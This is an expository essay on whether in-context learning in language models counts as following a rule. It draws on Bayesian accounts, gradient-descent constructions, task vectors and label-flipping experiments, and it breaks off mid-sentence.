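# Whether in-context learning amounts to rule-following in language models

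## Examples in a prompt and the question of rules

In-context learning is a language model's ability to do a task from examples in its prompt (the text a user supplies), with no change to the model. Given "1 + 3 = 5; 7 + 12 = 20; 8 + 3 =", for instance, a model may continue with 12. The two finished sums are wrong in ordinary arithmetic but correct if "+" means "add the two numbers, then add one", which makes 12 the answer to the third. Philosophers have long asked what it takes for a person to follow a rule rather than produce answers that happen to fit it. The question is hard to answer for language models because their developers trained them to predict text, and predicting this text well may be enough to produce 12.

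### What a language model computes

A language model is an artificial neural network, a large number of simple calculating units joined by connections of adjustable strength, the weights. It takes in text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes how probable each token in its vocabulary is as the next one. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, write the quantity as

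P(token i | token 1, token 2, …, token i − 1)

where the upright bar means "given". After "To be or not to", most of the probability might go to "be". To produce a longer text, a program picks a token, adds it to the end and runs the network again on the longer sequence. The program can take the most probable token every time or draw one at random according to the probabilities, so the same prompt need not always get the same answer.

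The weights come from training on next-token prediction. Developers run the network over a huge body of text and repeatedly adjust the weights to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. The usual penalty is −log p, where p is the probability the network gave to that token. If the text continues with 12 and the network had given 12 a probability of 0.8, the penalty is about 0.22. At a probability of 0.1, it is about 2.3. The penalty depends only on the actual next token, so truth affects it only to the extent that the text is accurate.

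This training produces a base model, which continues text plausibly but does not reliably follow instructions. Given the line "What is 8 + 3?", it might well add another quiz question. Post-training turns it into something like a chatbot. Developers train it further on selected pairs of prompts and responses, then adjust it towards the kinds of response that human raters ranked higher.

The fact that a model learned by predicting tokens does not show that it only predicts tokens, or that it follows no rules. Millière and Buckner call this mistaken inference the redescription fallacy. Even a base model's training objective does not fully describe what the model does, and post-training optimizes a model for things other than prediction. These points answer one argument against rule-following in models, but they give no reason to think that models do follow rules.

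### Prompts with and without examples

Researchers had already tried using the prompt to specify a task when Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, brought the practice to wide notice with GPT-3, an OpenAI model of 175 billion weights. The older method, fine-tuning, typically took thousands of labelled examples for each task and changed the weights. Brown and colleagues left the weights alone and varied the prompt:

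- A zero-shot prompt contains an instruction in ordinary language and no examples.
- A one-shot prompt adds one demonstration, that is, one worked example with its input and output.
- A few-shot prompt contains several demonstrations. For GPT-3 the number was typically between 10 and 100, as many as the model could take in at once.

Each prompt ends with a query, the new input that the model must answer. On TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, GPT-3 scored 64.3% zero-shot, 68.0% one-shot and 71.2% few-shot. Across tasks, demonstrations tended to help larger models more. Brown and colleagues deliberately chose terms that leave open whether a model learns a new task from the demonstrations or recognizes one from its training.

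The prompt about sums is a few-shot prompt with two demonstrations, a query and no instruction. It comes from *Neither Stochastic Parroting nor AGI* (Tayyar Madabushi, Torgbi and Bonial, 2025), which describes the task as a + b + 1 and gives 12 as a model's answer. That formula is the task rule, the general mapping from inputs to outputs that the demonstrations illustrate.

Ye, Jia and Ren (2025), in *Function Induction and Task Generalization*, tested how dependably six models of 7 to 14 billion weights pick up the add-one rule, using numbers up to 999 and as many as 32 demonstrations. All six managed the task to some extent and improved with more demonstrations. The better ones, Llama-3 and Phi-4, were nearly perfect with eight. On single-digit sums, Google's Gemma-2 got 33% right with four demonstrations and 86% with sixteen, so with only two it would presumably be wrong more often than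 not. Some of the wrong answers were ordinary sums, and others fitted neither ordinary addition nor the add-one rule.

### Two ways for 12 to be right

In ordinary arithmetic, 12 is wrong because 8 + 3 = 11. It can still be called right in two ways, which are easy to confuse.

One option is to treat the answer 12 as a prediction, which is right if it is the most likely continuation of the text. The probability that a model computes depends on the whole prompt, and after two sums that are each one too high, 12 may well be more likely than 11 as the answer to "8 + 3". (One can treat this shift as Bayesian updating, with the demonstrations as evidence about the task.) A system that only predicts could therefore also answer 12. Tayyar Madabushi and colleagues take the answer 12 as clear evidence against the view that models are "stochastic parrots", which merely produce the most likely next token,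 because the most likely token after "8 + 3" is almost certainly 11. Their argument overlooks how the earlier sums can change that probability.

The other way is to judge the answer by the task rule. Then 12 is right because 8 + 3 + 1 = 12, whether or not anyone has ever written it. Suppose a model gives 11 a probability of 0.5 and 12 a probability of 0.4. The add-one rule still requires 12, even though 11 is the model's most likely continuation. Or suppose the prompt is the top of a page of homework by a pupil who got the first two sums wrong and the third right, so the page continues with 11. Then 12 is a wrong prediction of the page but a correct application of the add-one rule.

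Prediction is also an odd standard for judging a model's output. In training there is always a real next token to compare with the network's estimate. When a user types in the three sums, the text usually stops at the equals sign, so there is no real next token for the output to match. "The likeliest continuation" must then mean either the likeliest by the model's own estimate, in which case the model's top choice cannot be wrong, or the likeliest among texts of this sort that people actually write.

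### According with a rule and following it

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022) illustrates what it is to fit a rule with someone who writes 2, 4, 6, 8, 10, following the rule "add 2". The continuation 12, 14, 16 accords with the rule, and 13, 19, 20 does not. Most philosophers accept that a rule sorts answers into right and wrong in this thin sense, but they disagree about whether it also creates an obligation, so that one *ought* to write 12 next. "Standard of correctness" here means whatever makes an output right or wrong in the thin sense, as opposed to likely or unlikely.

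It is easy to accord with a rule without following it. The cognitive scientist Pylyshyn (1988), in *Rules and Representations*, gives the example of the planets. Rules can describe their motion, but nobody would explain it by claiming that planets "access and use a representation of the rules". When Uranus strayed from its calculated orbit in the nineteenth century, astronomers looked for something missing from their calculations, rather than concluding that Uranus had made a mistake, and found Neptune.

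Pylyshyn admitted that planets are perhaps not the best example, because the laws of motion apply to physical properties and not to representations. His better example is early vision. Any flat image is compatible with indefinitely many solid scenes, yet the visual system usually settles on one, behaving as though it assumed, among other things, that light generally comes from above. On Pylyshyn's account, the system's structure excludes interpretations that would violate this assumption, although the system contains no explicit statement of it. Sherlock Holmes, by contrast, uses his beliefs about the crime to decide how much weight to give a clue.

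Some cases fall between the planet and Holmes. A set of rules may capture only the overall pattern in what a system does, or each rule may correspond to something separate inside it. Pylyshyn mentions one kind of evidence for separate counterparts, which is that individual rules can appear or disappear while the others stay. The strongest claim is that even the parts of a rule, such as the "a", the "b" and the "+ 1", have counterparts in the system.

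*Asymmetric Communication* (2026) defends a view of rule-following that does not depend on looking inside the system. On this view, a machine can match the regularities of arithmetic without following the rule of addition, because following a rule means belonging to a practice in which others can assess, correct and justify what one does. There is therefore no single agreed test for "following" a rule. The accounts agree that the rule must guide behaviour and that merely fitting the rule is not enough, but they differ on what counts as guidance.

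### Three questions

Applied to the prompt about sums, this gives three questions that people often ask as if they were one:

1. Does the model's behaviour fit the task rule?
2. Does the rule, or something that encodes it, guide the behaviour?
3. When an output departs from the rule, is it an error by the model's own standard or only by ours?

Fit depends on a model's outputs, and one output is weak evidence of it. The number 12 is already in the prompt, as part of the second sum, so a model that blindly copied numbers could give the right answer by luck. Ye and colleagues guarded against a similar accident by excluding test cases whose correct answer had appeared as the answer to an earlier sum. A serious test of fit needs many queries, including some unlike the demonstrations.

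Even if a model's answers fit a rule perfectly over many queries, that would not settle whether the rule guided them. A device that looked up the add-one answer for every pair of numbers up to 999 in a table would always be right within that range, but it would do no adding. Conversely, a pupil who understands the add-one rule and is working by it may miscount and write 13, so a rule can guide the work even when the answer doesn't fit it. To tell whether a rule guided the answers, one has to know how they came about, and perhaps the circumstances around them.

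Millière and Buckner illustrate the problem of error with a frog. Some state of its nervous system occurs when a fly passes and occasionally when a bee does. If the state stands for whatever causes it, then it stands for "fly or bee" and is never mistaken. To say that the frog got it wrong about the bee, one needs a reason why the state was supposed to be about flies, and the usual reason appeals to its function. A model that answers 11 to the prompt about sums raises the same problem. One can describe it as failing at the add-one task or, equally well, as succeeding at another task, such as continuing the text with true arithmetic. A faulty pocket calculator is an easier case because its makers intended it to add, so its fault is an error by their standard. The remaining question is whether a model given two odd sums has any standard besides its makers' and its users'.

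### What hangs on the answers

Whether a model is following the add-one rule affects how far its next answer can be trusted. Suppose it has got twenty of these sums right. If the rule is guiding its outputs, the twenty-first should be right too, barring slips. If the outputs come from something that merely coincides with the rule on the sums tried so far, the twenty successes are much weaker evidence about how it will do on sums of a different kind.

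Barman, Naim and Asher (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge*, argue that no finite run of successes establishes that a model has acquired a rule. They take the argument from the philosopher Saul Kripke, whose invented function "quus" agrees with "plus" on every sum a person has done so far. In their experiment, models trained to add numbers up to a certain length were almost always right within that length, but their accuracy collapsed on longer numbers, even though the rule of addition is the same. The researchers also examined six remedies from the literature. Many raised the length at which accuracy collapsed, some by a lot, but none removed the collapse.

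Barman and colleagues accept that a system with the right rule might get gradually worse on long numbers because it lacks memory or precision, but their models failed suddenly, which they take as evidence against the models having learned the rule. This evidence is weaker than it may look, because other work they cite ties success on longer numbers to how a model encodes the positions of digits. A model could in principle have the right procedure and still fail because it confuses those positions. These models also learned addition through changes to their weights, so the result applies only by analogy to rules picked up from a prompt.

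The question also affects what people mean when they say that a model made a mistake. In a passage that the programmer Simon Willison quotes on his blog (Willison (2024)), the paper *ChatGPT is bullshit* accepts that a sentence can be a likely continuation because it is true, but denies that this gives a chatbot any intention to convey truths. The Astral Codex Ten post *Shameless Guesses, Not Hallucinations* describes all of a model's training as guessing, which would make a false output a wrong guess.

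In training, however, a bad guess is still wrong about the next token of a real text. In use, there is usually no such text. If a user who wanted 12 gets 11, calling that a mistake could mean that the output didn't serve the user's purpose, as when people call a slow clock wrong. The model itself would have made a mistake only if it fell short of a standard of its own, as the pupil did by writing 13 when adding one.

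## How a model works out the task from examples

A model receives the three sums as one string of text, and something in the network turns that string into a high or low probability for 12. Researchers have explained this step as weighing up possible tasks, as a small learning procedure that runs inside the network, and as the work of particular components that they can find and disable. The first explanation describes which probabilities a given prompt produces, while the other two describe the machinery that produces them, so one model could fit more than one explanation.

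### Weighing up the possible tasks

The Bayesian explanation starts from the training text. In *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021) imagined training documents that each have a hidden "concept", which determines what tends to follow what. In a short biography, for example, a name leads to a nationality and then to an occupation. To predict such documents well, a network has to work out the concept from the text so far. A few-shot prompt draws on the same ability. After "Albert Einstein was German" and "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian", GPT-3's most probable continuation of "Marie Curie was" is "Polish".

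Treat the concepts as a list of rules r, and write D for the demonstrations, x for the query and y for a possible answer. The explanation then comes to

P(y | x, D) = Σ P(y | x, r) P(r | D)

where the sum runs over all the rules on the list. The demonstrations and the query go in, along with a prior probability for each rule, which reflects how common it was in training. Each demonstration multiplies a rule's probability by the probability that the rule gives to that demonstration, and rescaling makes the total 1 again. What comes out is a probability for each answer: the average of what the rules predict, with the more probable rules counting for more.

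Suppose that only two rules are on the list for the prompt about sums. Ordinary addition has a prior probability of 0.999 and the add-one rule has 0.001. Each rule gives its own answer with probability 0.99 and any particular nearby wrong answer with probability 0.001. The first demonstration, "1 + 3 = 5", is a slip under ordinary addition and the expected answer under the add-one rule:

- ordinary addition: 0.999 × 0.001 = 0.000999
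- add-one: 0.001 × 0.99 = 0.00099

The two products are almost equal, so a single odd sum raises the probability of the add-one rule from one in a thousand to about one in two. The second odd sum favours the rule by another factor of 990, which makes it almost certain.

| Demonstrations | Probability of the add-one rule | Probability of answering 11 | Probability of answering 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
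| 0 | 0.1% | 98.9% | 0.2% |
| 1 | 49.8% | 49.8% | 49.3% |
| 2 | 99.9% | 0.2% | 98.9% |

In this calculation, the predictor shifts probability between rules to predict the next token, but it never chooses one. In the Bayesian picture, then, inferring a rule is a way of predicting the next token, so proof that a model had inferred the add-one rule would not show that it was doing anything besides predicting.

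Under this account, the model assigns weights to possible rules, with two reservations. First, the formula describes the model's output probabilities, so a network could match it without any component that represents P(r | D). Second, the rule has to be on the list from the start, because a rule with a prior of zero stays at zero whatever the demonstrations are. Xie and colleagues assumed that the concept behind the prompt was one of those behind the training text. The account is therefore better at explaining how examples select a task than how a model could acquire a new one. Later work has loosened this restriction. *The Mystery of In-Context Learning* (2023), a survey, lists several Bayesian successors, including a finding that transformers (the type of network behind today's language models) imitate a Bayesian predictor even on kinds of function absent from their training.

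Xie and colleagues also had to account for how prompts differ from documents. A prompt may jump from "German" to "Mahatma Gandhi", which a biography wouldn't do. They proved that, given enough demonstrations, the predictor still reaches the lowest possible error if each demonstration provides more information about the concept than the unnatural jumps take away. They then trained small networks on artificial text built to this pattern. The networks learned from examples in the prompt, and did better with more examples and with longer ones. When the researchers removed the hidden concepts from the training text, the networks became much worse at learning from examples. LSTMs, an older type of network, could also learn this way, so the ability does not depend on the transformer's design.

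### Are real models Bayesian?

Real models learn from demonstrations far more slowly than the predictor in the table. In the tests by Ye and colleagues, Gemma-2 needed twelve extra demonstrations to get from 33% to 86% on single-digit sums. Its odds of a right answer therefore rose by a factor of about 1.2 per extra demonstration, compared with 990 in the worked example. The comparison is rough because Gemma-2's figure comes from the share of right answers over many prompts, while the predictor's comes from a probability on one prompt. The slower rate is compatible with the Bayesian account, since a network trained on the web has seen a great many typing errors, puzzles and odd notations, and may have hundreds of rival explanations for a wrong sum. But learning curves are weak evidence for or against the account, because a suitable choice of priors will fit almost any curve.

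A more telling test mixes tasks in one prompt. In *Everything Everywhere All at Once*, Xiong, Cai and colleagues (2024) gave GPT-3.5, Llama-3 70B and Qwen-1.5 72B prompts with twenty demonstrations of each of three or four tasks, in random order. In one set the task was always addition, but the answer came in digits or in English, French or Spanish words. In every set, the models typically gave a noticeable share of the probability to at least two tasks, which is what a weighted sum over rules would produce. The shares were uneven even though each task had the same number of demonstrations. Llama-3 gave more probability to answers in digits, and Qwen to answers in English.

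The same researchers trained a small network on prompts that each showed a single task, from "add 0" to "add 9". When they then mixed "add 2" and "add 6" in one prompt, the network divided its probability roughly in proportion to the mix. They regard their results as support for the Bayesian view, but the proportions are hard to reconcile with its simplest version, in which one rule is behind the whole prompt. If a prompt has six demonstrations of "add 2" and four of "add 6", then at the error rates of the worked example, each of the two extra demonstrations multiplies the odds of "add 2" by 990. "Add 2" should therefore get practically all the probability, not 60%. A predictor designed for alternating tasks would follow the proportions, but the small network was trained only on single-task prompts.

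Xiong, Cai and colleagues also describe how a transformer could produce such proportions. It would check each demonstration against every task it can do, mark the tasks that fit, and average the marks. This procedure counts matches instead of multiplying probabilities as Bayes' rule does. They proved that weights that carry out this procedure exist, but did not prove that training finds them.

Researchers studying large models still use the Bayesian framework. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) applies it to models in practical use and extends it to activation steering, in which researchers change a model's behaviour by directly altering its internal state. They now use the framework to predict how behaviour will change with the prompt, but it does not establish which components of the model produce that behaviour.

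### A learning procedure inside the network

A transformer keeps a vector, which is a long list of numbers, for each token and updates it through a series of layers. Each layer contains attention heads. A head scores each earlier token by comparing its vector with the current token's vector, then adds a mixture of the earlier tokens' contents to the current vector, with higher-scoring tokens contributing more. The demonstrations can affect the answer to the query only through attention.

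von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues (2022), in *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent*, showed that this route is enough for a kind of learning. Gradient descent is the standard method of training a network: measure the error on some examples, then move each weight a little in the direction that reduces the error. Their idea was that a transformer can do the same to a much smaller model, one that exists only for the duration of the prompt, while its own weights stay fixed.

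In their construction the demonstrations are pairs of an input x₁, x₂, … (a list of numbers) and an output y₁, y₂, …, and the small model is linear: it predicts y = Wx. With N demonstrations, its error is

L(W) = (1/2N) Σ (Wxᵢ − yᵢ)²

One step of gradient descent, with step size η, changes W by −(η/N) Σ (Wxᵢ − yᵢ)xᵢ. If W starts at zero, the prediction for a query x after that step is

ŷ = (η/N) Σ yᵢ (xᵢ · x)

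where xᵢ · x is a number that is larger the more closely the two inputs point the same way. W has dropped out of the last formula. What remains is a sum of the demonstrated outputs, each scaled by how well its input matches the query, and an attention head can compute exactly that. A single layer can therefore give the answer that a step of training would have given, without any training taking place.

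To illustrate with the sums, suppose the small model predicts the ordinary sum plus b, with b starting at zero. The answers in both demonstrations are then 1 higher than the model's predictions, so the error L is 1/2. A step of size 1 moves b from 0 to 1, which reduces the error to zero and raises the prediction for 8 + 3 from 11 to 12. With a step size of 0.5, b would move to 0.5, then 0.75, and approach 1 over several layers.

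Von Oswald and colleagues trained simple attention-only networks on prompts of ten input-output pairs, using a new random linear rule to generate the pairs in each prompt. A one-layer network made almost the same predictions as one step of gradient descent, and its weights had essentially the form the researchers had constructed to perform that step. Deeper networks outperformed plain gradient descent. The networks lacked a normalizing step that standard attention includes, and the researchers expected their findings to explain only a limited part of in-context learning.

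This account would give someone looking for a rule an objective that the computation reduces, the mismatch with the demonstrations. That objective differs from the developers' training objective, which would matter to any argument that the examples give the model a function of its own. The add-one rule itself would appear as the value b = 1, held for as long as the prompt lasts.

### Does gradient descent happen in real models?

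In *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?*, Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2023) argued that even if some transformer can carry out gradient descent, this does not show that a model trained on ordinary text does so. The small networks had trained only on sequences of examples like those they would later be given, whereas a base model learns from text that seldom looks like a few-shot prompt. The construction also builds the number of demonstrations into the weights, through the factor 1/N, although users vary that number between prompts.

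Some of their other evidence is weaker. At the size of LLaMA-7B, the construction would make more than 99.99% of the entries in certain matrices zero, and the real matrices have far fewer entries close to zero. But von Oswald and colleagues had pointed out that only certain products of the matrices need to match their construction, and matrices with few zeros can have a product with many.

The order of the examples is a better test of whether in-context learning is equivalent to gradient descent. Ordinary gradient descent averages the error over all the examples, so their order makes no difference. But when Shen and colleagues gave LLaMA-7B eight demonstrations in ten different orders, its output probabilities changed. *In-context Learning and Gradient Descent Revisited* (2023) responds that gradient descent is sensitive to order when it takes the examples one at a time, which could explain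 the result. According to *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), a survey of theory, constructions in which each token has access only to earlier ones do lead to one-at-a-time gradient descent, but their step size never shrinks, so they aren't guaranteed to reach the best solution. Shen and colleagues also compared prompting LLaMA-7B with training it on the same demonstrations, and found that the two changed its output probabilities differently. They concluded that the equivalence was still an open hypothesis.

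Even small networks trained for the purpose may not run the algorithm they seem to run. *The Illusion of Replacement* (2026) reports work by Hill and colleagues on transformers trained to fit lines to examples by least squares (finding the line with the smallest total squared error). The networks failed on prompts that differed in kind from those in training, where an algorithm that computed the least-squares line would have worked. The result is weaker evidence against gradient descent, because a few steps with a step size tuned to one range of inputs can also fail outside that range.

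Kaneko and Baldwin (2026), in *In-Context Learning as Implicit Policy Gradient*, extended the theory to prompts that list earlier outputs with scores for their quality. They proved that attention can combine these outputs as a standard method for learning from rewards does, although the match is exact only under simplifying conditions. In the language models they tested, output shifted towards high-scoring examples, and attention to an example correlated with its score. The original claim now rests only on a proof of what transformers can do and on partial resemblances in models trained on text.

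### Components that copy and components that carry a task

Another line of research traces which components inside a trained model affect its answer. Its best-known discovery is the induction head, which *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) defines by a copying pattern. If A was followed by B earlier in the text, the head makes B more likely after another A. First, an early head records at each token which token came before it. A later head then finds the tokens whose record matches the current token and raises their probability. Since the pattern works for any A and B, the model can repeat sequences that were not in its training data. The paper also argues that induction heads play a major part in in-context learning in general, beyond literal copying.

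Literal copying would not produce 12 in the prompt about sums. The last token is an equals sign, and 5 and 20 followed the earlier equals signs. A head that matched a longer stretch, "3 =", would favour 5, because the first sum is "1 + 3 = 5". To answer 12 for the right reason, a model needs a mechanism that carries over the relation between sum and answer rather than the earlier answers.

Hendel, Geva and Globerson (2023), in *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors*, found such a carrier for simple tasks. Their procedure can be illustrated with fruit and vegetables:

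1. Run the model on "Apple → Red, Lime → Green, Plum →", where "Plum" is only a stand-in for a query.
2. Save the vector at the last arrow after one of the middle layers.
3. Run the model again on "Corn →" alone, and overwrite the vector at the arrow with the saved one.
4. See whether the model answers "Yellow".

The second run contains no demonstrations, and the saved vector comes from a prompt that never mentioned corn. The vector must therefore contain whatever the model got from the demonstrations, in a form that applies to new queries. Across 18 tasks and seven models, this procedure kept around 80 to 90% of the accuracy of ordinary few-shot prompting. Without the vector, the models reached 10 to 20%.

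Hendel and colleagues also tested cases where the vector and the demonstrations conflicted. When the demonstrations changed verbs from present to past tense but the inserted vector was for adding "-ing", the model produced the "-ing" form 95% of the time. When the demonstrations gave the next letter but the vector was for changing a letter to a capital, the model followed the vector 77% of the time. So changing the vector changes what the model does, even when the examples in the prompt show a different task.

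Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, traced similar vectors to particular attention heads. They recorded each head's average output over many prompts for one task. Then they ran the model on prompts with shuffled answers, replaced one head's output at a time with its recorded average, and measured how much this raised the probability of the right answer. In GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights, they added up the average outputs of the ten heads with the largest effect. Inserting this sum, called a "function vector", into prompts without demonstrations raised average accuracy on six tasks from 5.5% to 57.5%. In the larger Llama 2 70B, accuracy rose from 8.2% to 83.8%. Both results count only queries that the model could answer when given ten demonstrations. The vectors also worked in running prose. With the vector for opposites, GPT-J completed "When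 I think of the word …, it usually means" with an opposite 68% of the time, but it almost never did so without the vector.

The most concrete candidate for a rule in these explanations is the function vector, a reusable state that causes the model to do the task. It may still be less than a rule. Todd and colleagues found that the vector loses its effect when they insert it in a late layer, which suggests that it triggers a procedure in the layers above rather than carrying out the task itself. For matching countries to capitals, that procedure could be a table lookup, and the vector would then be more like the name of a routine than a description of what the routine does.

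### The add-one rule inside Gemma-2

Looking up stored answers is a less plausible explanation for add-one sums, such as "1 + 3 = 5", which hardly occur in ordinary text. Ye and colleagues traced how Gemma-2 handles them. By the equals sign in each demonstration, the early layers have prepared the ordinary sum, in this case 4. At the next token, 5, one group of heads records the discrepancy. At the final equals sign, a second group retrieves this record and raises the answer by one. A third group, in the last few layers, appears to combine the results. This mechanism resembles an induction head, but it carries "one more than expected" instead of a token.

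Ye and colleagues then replaced the outputs of the six main heads in the second group with the outputs those heads gave on a prompt of correct sums. With sixteen demonstrations, accuracy on add-one sums fell from 86% to zero, and the model gave the ordinary sum every time. Doing the same to six random heads had little effect. The add-one step can thus disappear while addition stays intact, which is the kind of evidence Pylyshyn mentioned for a rule with its own counterpart inside the system. The experiment replaced "add one" with "add nothing" rather than simply removing a step, but it still shows that the two steps are separable.

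Several attention heads produce the "+ 1" only in combination. One raises the probability of the number that is one more than the ordinary sum, another lowers the probability of the ordinary sum, and a third favours larger digits in general. The same heads also help the model add two, move letters along the alphabet and shift the answers to multiple-choice questions by one place. The heads can therefore serve different rules, depending on the information they carry on a given prompt.

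Arithmetic in base 8, where the digits stop at 7, showed how crude this mechanism can be. A model that starts from the base-10 sum has to adjust it in some cases and leave it alone in others. Gemma-2 made the adjustment in 7% of the relevant prompts where it wasn't needed, and left the sum unchanged in 68% or 83% of those where it was, depending on the kind of carrying involved. It could learn to add two, but couldn't reliably learn to add two only if the digits carry. The add-one answers also don't seem to have all come from the traced mechanism. Gemma-2 and Mistral did better when the right answer had already appeared in the prompt, which suggests that they were partly copying.

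Later research examines how task vectors form. Todd and colleagues had averaged over many prompts, which could hide what a particular prompt contributes. *How Few-Shot Examples Add Up* (2026) instead extracts a function vector from a single few-shot prompt and tests whether it makes the right answer the most probable one in an uninformative prompt. *Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2025) had proposed a similar test, which counts a task vector as formed if inserting it works nearly as well as giving the demonstrations and better than giving none. *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2025) conjectures that the vector is a weighted sum of the demonstrations, but says the underlying mechanism is poorly understood.

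Tang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *In-Context Learning Operates as Concept Subspace Learning*, found that the recoverable information about the task was concentrated in a few of the thousands of dimensions in a model's vectors. Swapping the contents of those dimensions redirected the model's predictions to a different relation, while swapping the same number of random dimensions had little effect. They do not claim to have found the whole circuit.

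### Which mechanism operates when

*Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (2025) reports that induction heads and the heads behind function vectors are different sets, though the two are correlated. Ye and colleagues found a third set, which in Llama 2 sits in the last few layers and does not overlap with the heads that Todd and colleagues identified. A transformer evidently has several ways to use its examples, so the question has become what determines which one it uses.

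In *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026) studied how two-layer networks work out a task from examples. They generated sequences of symbols from a fixed number of random processes in which the next symbol depends only on the current one. A network can predict such a sequence by task recognition, which means identifying which of the known processes produced it. It can instead use task learning, which means counting what has followed the current symbol so far in the sequence. Task learning also works for processes the network wasn't trained on.

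The number of processes in training largely determined which method the networks used. Below about 94, they came to rely on recognition. Above that number, they abruptly developed a form of induction head and could handle new processes. With further training, many of these networks gradually switched from this general method to recognition, and the general method should last only above an estimated 7,000 processes. Slowing the growth of the induction head, with nothing else changed, roughly doubled the lower threshold, so that threshold depends on more than which method eventually predicts better. Two models that do equally well on familiar tasks could therefore be using different mechanisms, depending on what they trained on and for how long.

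The recognizing networks also connect the Bayesian account to the task vectors. Such a network encodes each pair of neighbouring symbols and averages the codes into a task vector. Moving the vector from one sequence to another made the network predict as though the second sequence came from the process that produced the first. Gibson and colleagues found that these vectors encode the probability of each process given the sequence, rather than the raw counts of pairs. In these networks, P(r | D) therefore corresponds to a state that researchers can locate and move, as well as describing behaviour from the outside.

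The results are less clear-cut in a model of ordinary size. *Belief or Circuitry?* (2026) tests Llama-3.1-8B on interleaved random walks from two different hidden networks, where each walk is a sequence that wanders between neighbouring points. If induction heads were simply copying, the model should treat the two networks alike, whereas if it were inferring a hidden structure, the shape of the networks should bias how the evidence builds up. The bias appeared, but the paper concludes that inference and copying may not be competing explanations, because the model seems to do both.

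Xiong, Ji-An and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models reorganize representational geometry during in-context learning*, studied what makes a task easy or hard to learn from examples. They tested eight models of 1 to 27 billion weights. Each model represents a sentence as a point in a space of many dimensions. They divided the points in two with a flat boundary, labelled each sentence by its side, and gave the model labelled sentences as demonstrations. When the boundary cut across a direction in which the sentences differed a lot, accuracy rose quickly with more demonstrations, and the two classes moved apart in the model's final layer. When it cut across a direction in which the sentences differed little, even hundreds of demonstrations had little effect.

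They also compared the models' answers with six simple learning procedures working from the same final-layer points. The best match was a procedure that averages the examples of each class and assigns a new sentence to the class with the nearer average. A gradient-descent learner and a Bayesian learner both fit less well. The Bayesian learner's poorer fit does not refute the account of Xie and colleagues, because that learner estimated class averages rather than weighing up a list of rules. Some of the other procedures got more labels right than the models did, so the models were not making the best use of their examples. All the labelling rules had the same simple form, in which a sentence's label depended on which side of a boundary it fell. Whether a model could learn a rule depended on how that boundary lay relative to distinctions the model already drew between sentences.

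## What changes when the examples are wrong

In the prompt about sums, both demonstrations are wrong by ordinary arithmetic. A model that answers 12 has followed them anyway, while one that answers 11 has apparently recognized the task as addition and ignored the errors in the demonstrations. To find out which response is more common, researchers have mostly used classification tasks, where each output is a label from a short list. If the demonstrations determine what counts as a correct answer, changing their labels should change the model's answers.

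Suppose the task is to sort film reviews, and the query is "I loved every minute". Experimenters have used four kinds of label:

| Labels | "A wonderful film" | "A dull plot" | Answer if the model follows the demonstrations | Answer if it only recognizes the task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | positive | negative | positive | positive |
| Random | by coin toss | by coin toss | no consistent answer | positive |
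| Reversed | negative | positive | negative | positive |
| Arbitrary | foo | bar | foo | no basis for choosing |

When the labels are correct, the two kinds of model give the same answers, so a good score on an ordinary few-shot prompt does not show where those answers came from.

### Random labels

In *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022) tested six models, with 774 million to 175 billion parameters, using sixteen demonstrations per prompt. The tests covered 26 classification and multiple-choice datasets, but only six of these for the two largest models. Replacing the correct labels in the demonstrations with random ones typically lowered scores by 0 to 5 points, with an average drop of 2.6 points in classification and 1.7 in multiple choice. They inferred that the models could match inputs to labels well without learning how from the pairs in the prompt.

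Other features of the demonstrations mattered more. Swapping the inputs for unrelated text lowered most models' scores by 3 to 16 points. Using random English words as labels lowered scores by 5 to 16 points when the model had to produce the label itself. The models therefore seemed to use the demonstrations to identify the kind of input text, the available labels and the answer format.

Random labels are a weak test of whether a model uses the input-label pairs, because they don't support a rival rule. In a task with two labels, about half of the random ones are correct, so on average they support the usual labelling and its reverse equally. On the Bayesian account, this evidence cancels out and the model's answers depend on its prior. A model that took every label into account could therefore still give the usual answers.

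In a harder test, Min and colleagues made all the labels wrong. GPT-J lost nearly 10 points in classification, but in multiple choice it kept 97% of the benefit of having demonstrations.

### Reversed and arbitrary labels

Reversed labels give a model a competing rule to follow. In *Larger language models do in-context learning differently*, Wei, Lu and colleagues (2023) reversed a growing share of the labels in six two-label tasks, with sixteen demonstrations per label. They still scored answers by the true labels, so a model that followed the reversed ones would score below 50%.

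The accuracy of text-davinci-002, an OpenAI model, fell from 90.3% with correct labels to 22.5% when all the labels in the examples were reversed. If the model had reversed every answer, its accuracy would have been 9.7%. Small models hardly changed their answers, and no GPT-3 model's accuracy fell clearly below chance. The researchers concluded that only large models can override what a label normally means.

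They also replaced the labels with "foo" and "bar", which removes the conflict and means the model can learn the task only from the pairs. Large models lost little accuracy, while small ones lost a lot. When judging whether one sentence follows from another, Google's PaLM did no better than chance at 8 and 62 billion weights but well above chance at 540 billion.

The results depended on instruction tuning as well as size. Instruction tuning, a form of post-training on tasks phrased as instructions, helped models learn arbitrary labels but made them less likely to follow reversed ones. The instruction-tuned version of the smallest PaLM model beat the original by 9.6 points on "foo" and "bar". With reversed labels, the tuned models' accuracy never fell below chance, whereas the originals' fell as low as 31%. *Symbol tuning improves in-context learning in language models* (2023) reports that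 further training on tasks with arbitrary labels restored the ability to follow reversed labels, even though that training contained none. *Why Larger Language Models Do In-context Learning Differently?* (2024) also found that reversed labels swayed larger models more than smaller ones, in both base and chat versions.

### Recognizing a task and learning one

The distinction between task recognition and task learning makes sense of much of this. Pan, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context*, define recognition by what the model can do without. If a model only recognizes the task, then

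P(y | x, the input-label pairs) = P(y | x, the inputs, the labels)

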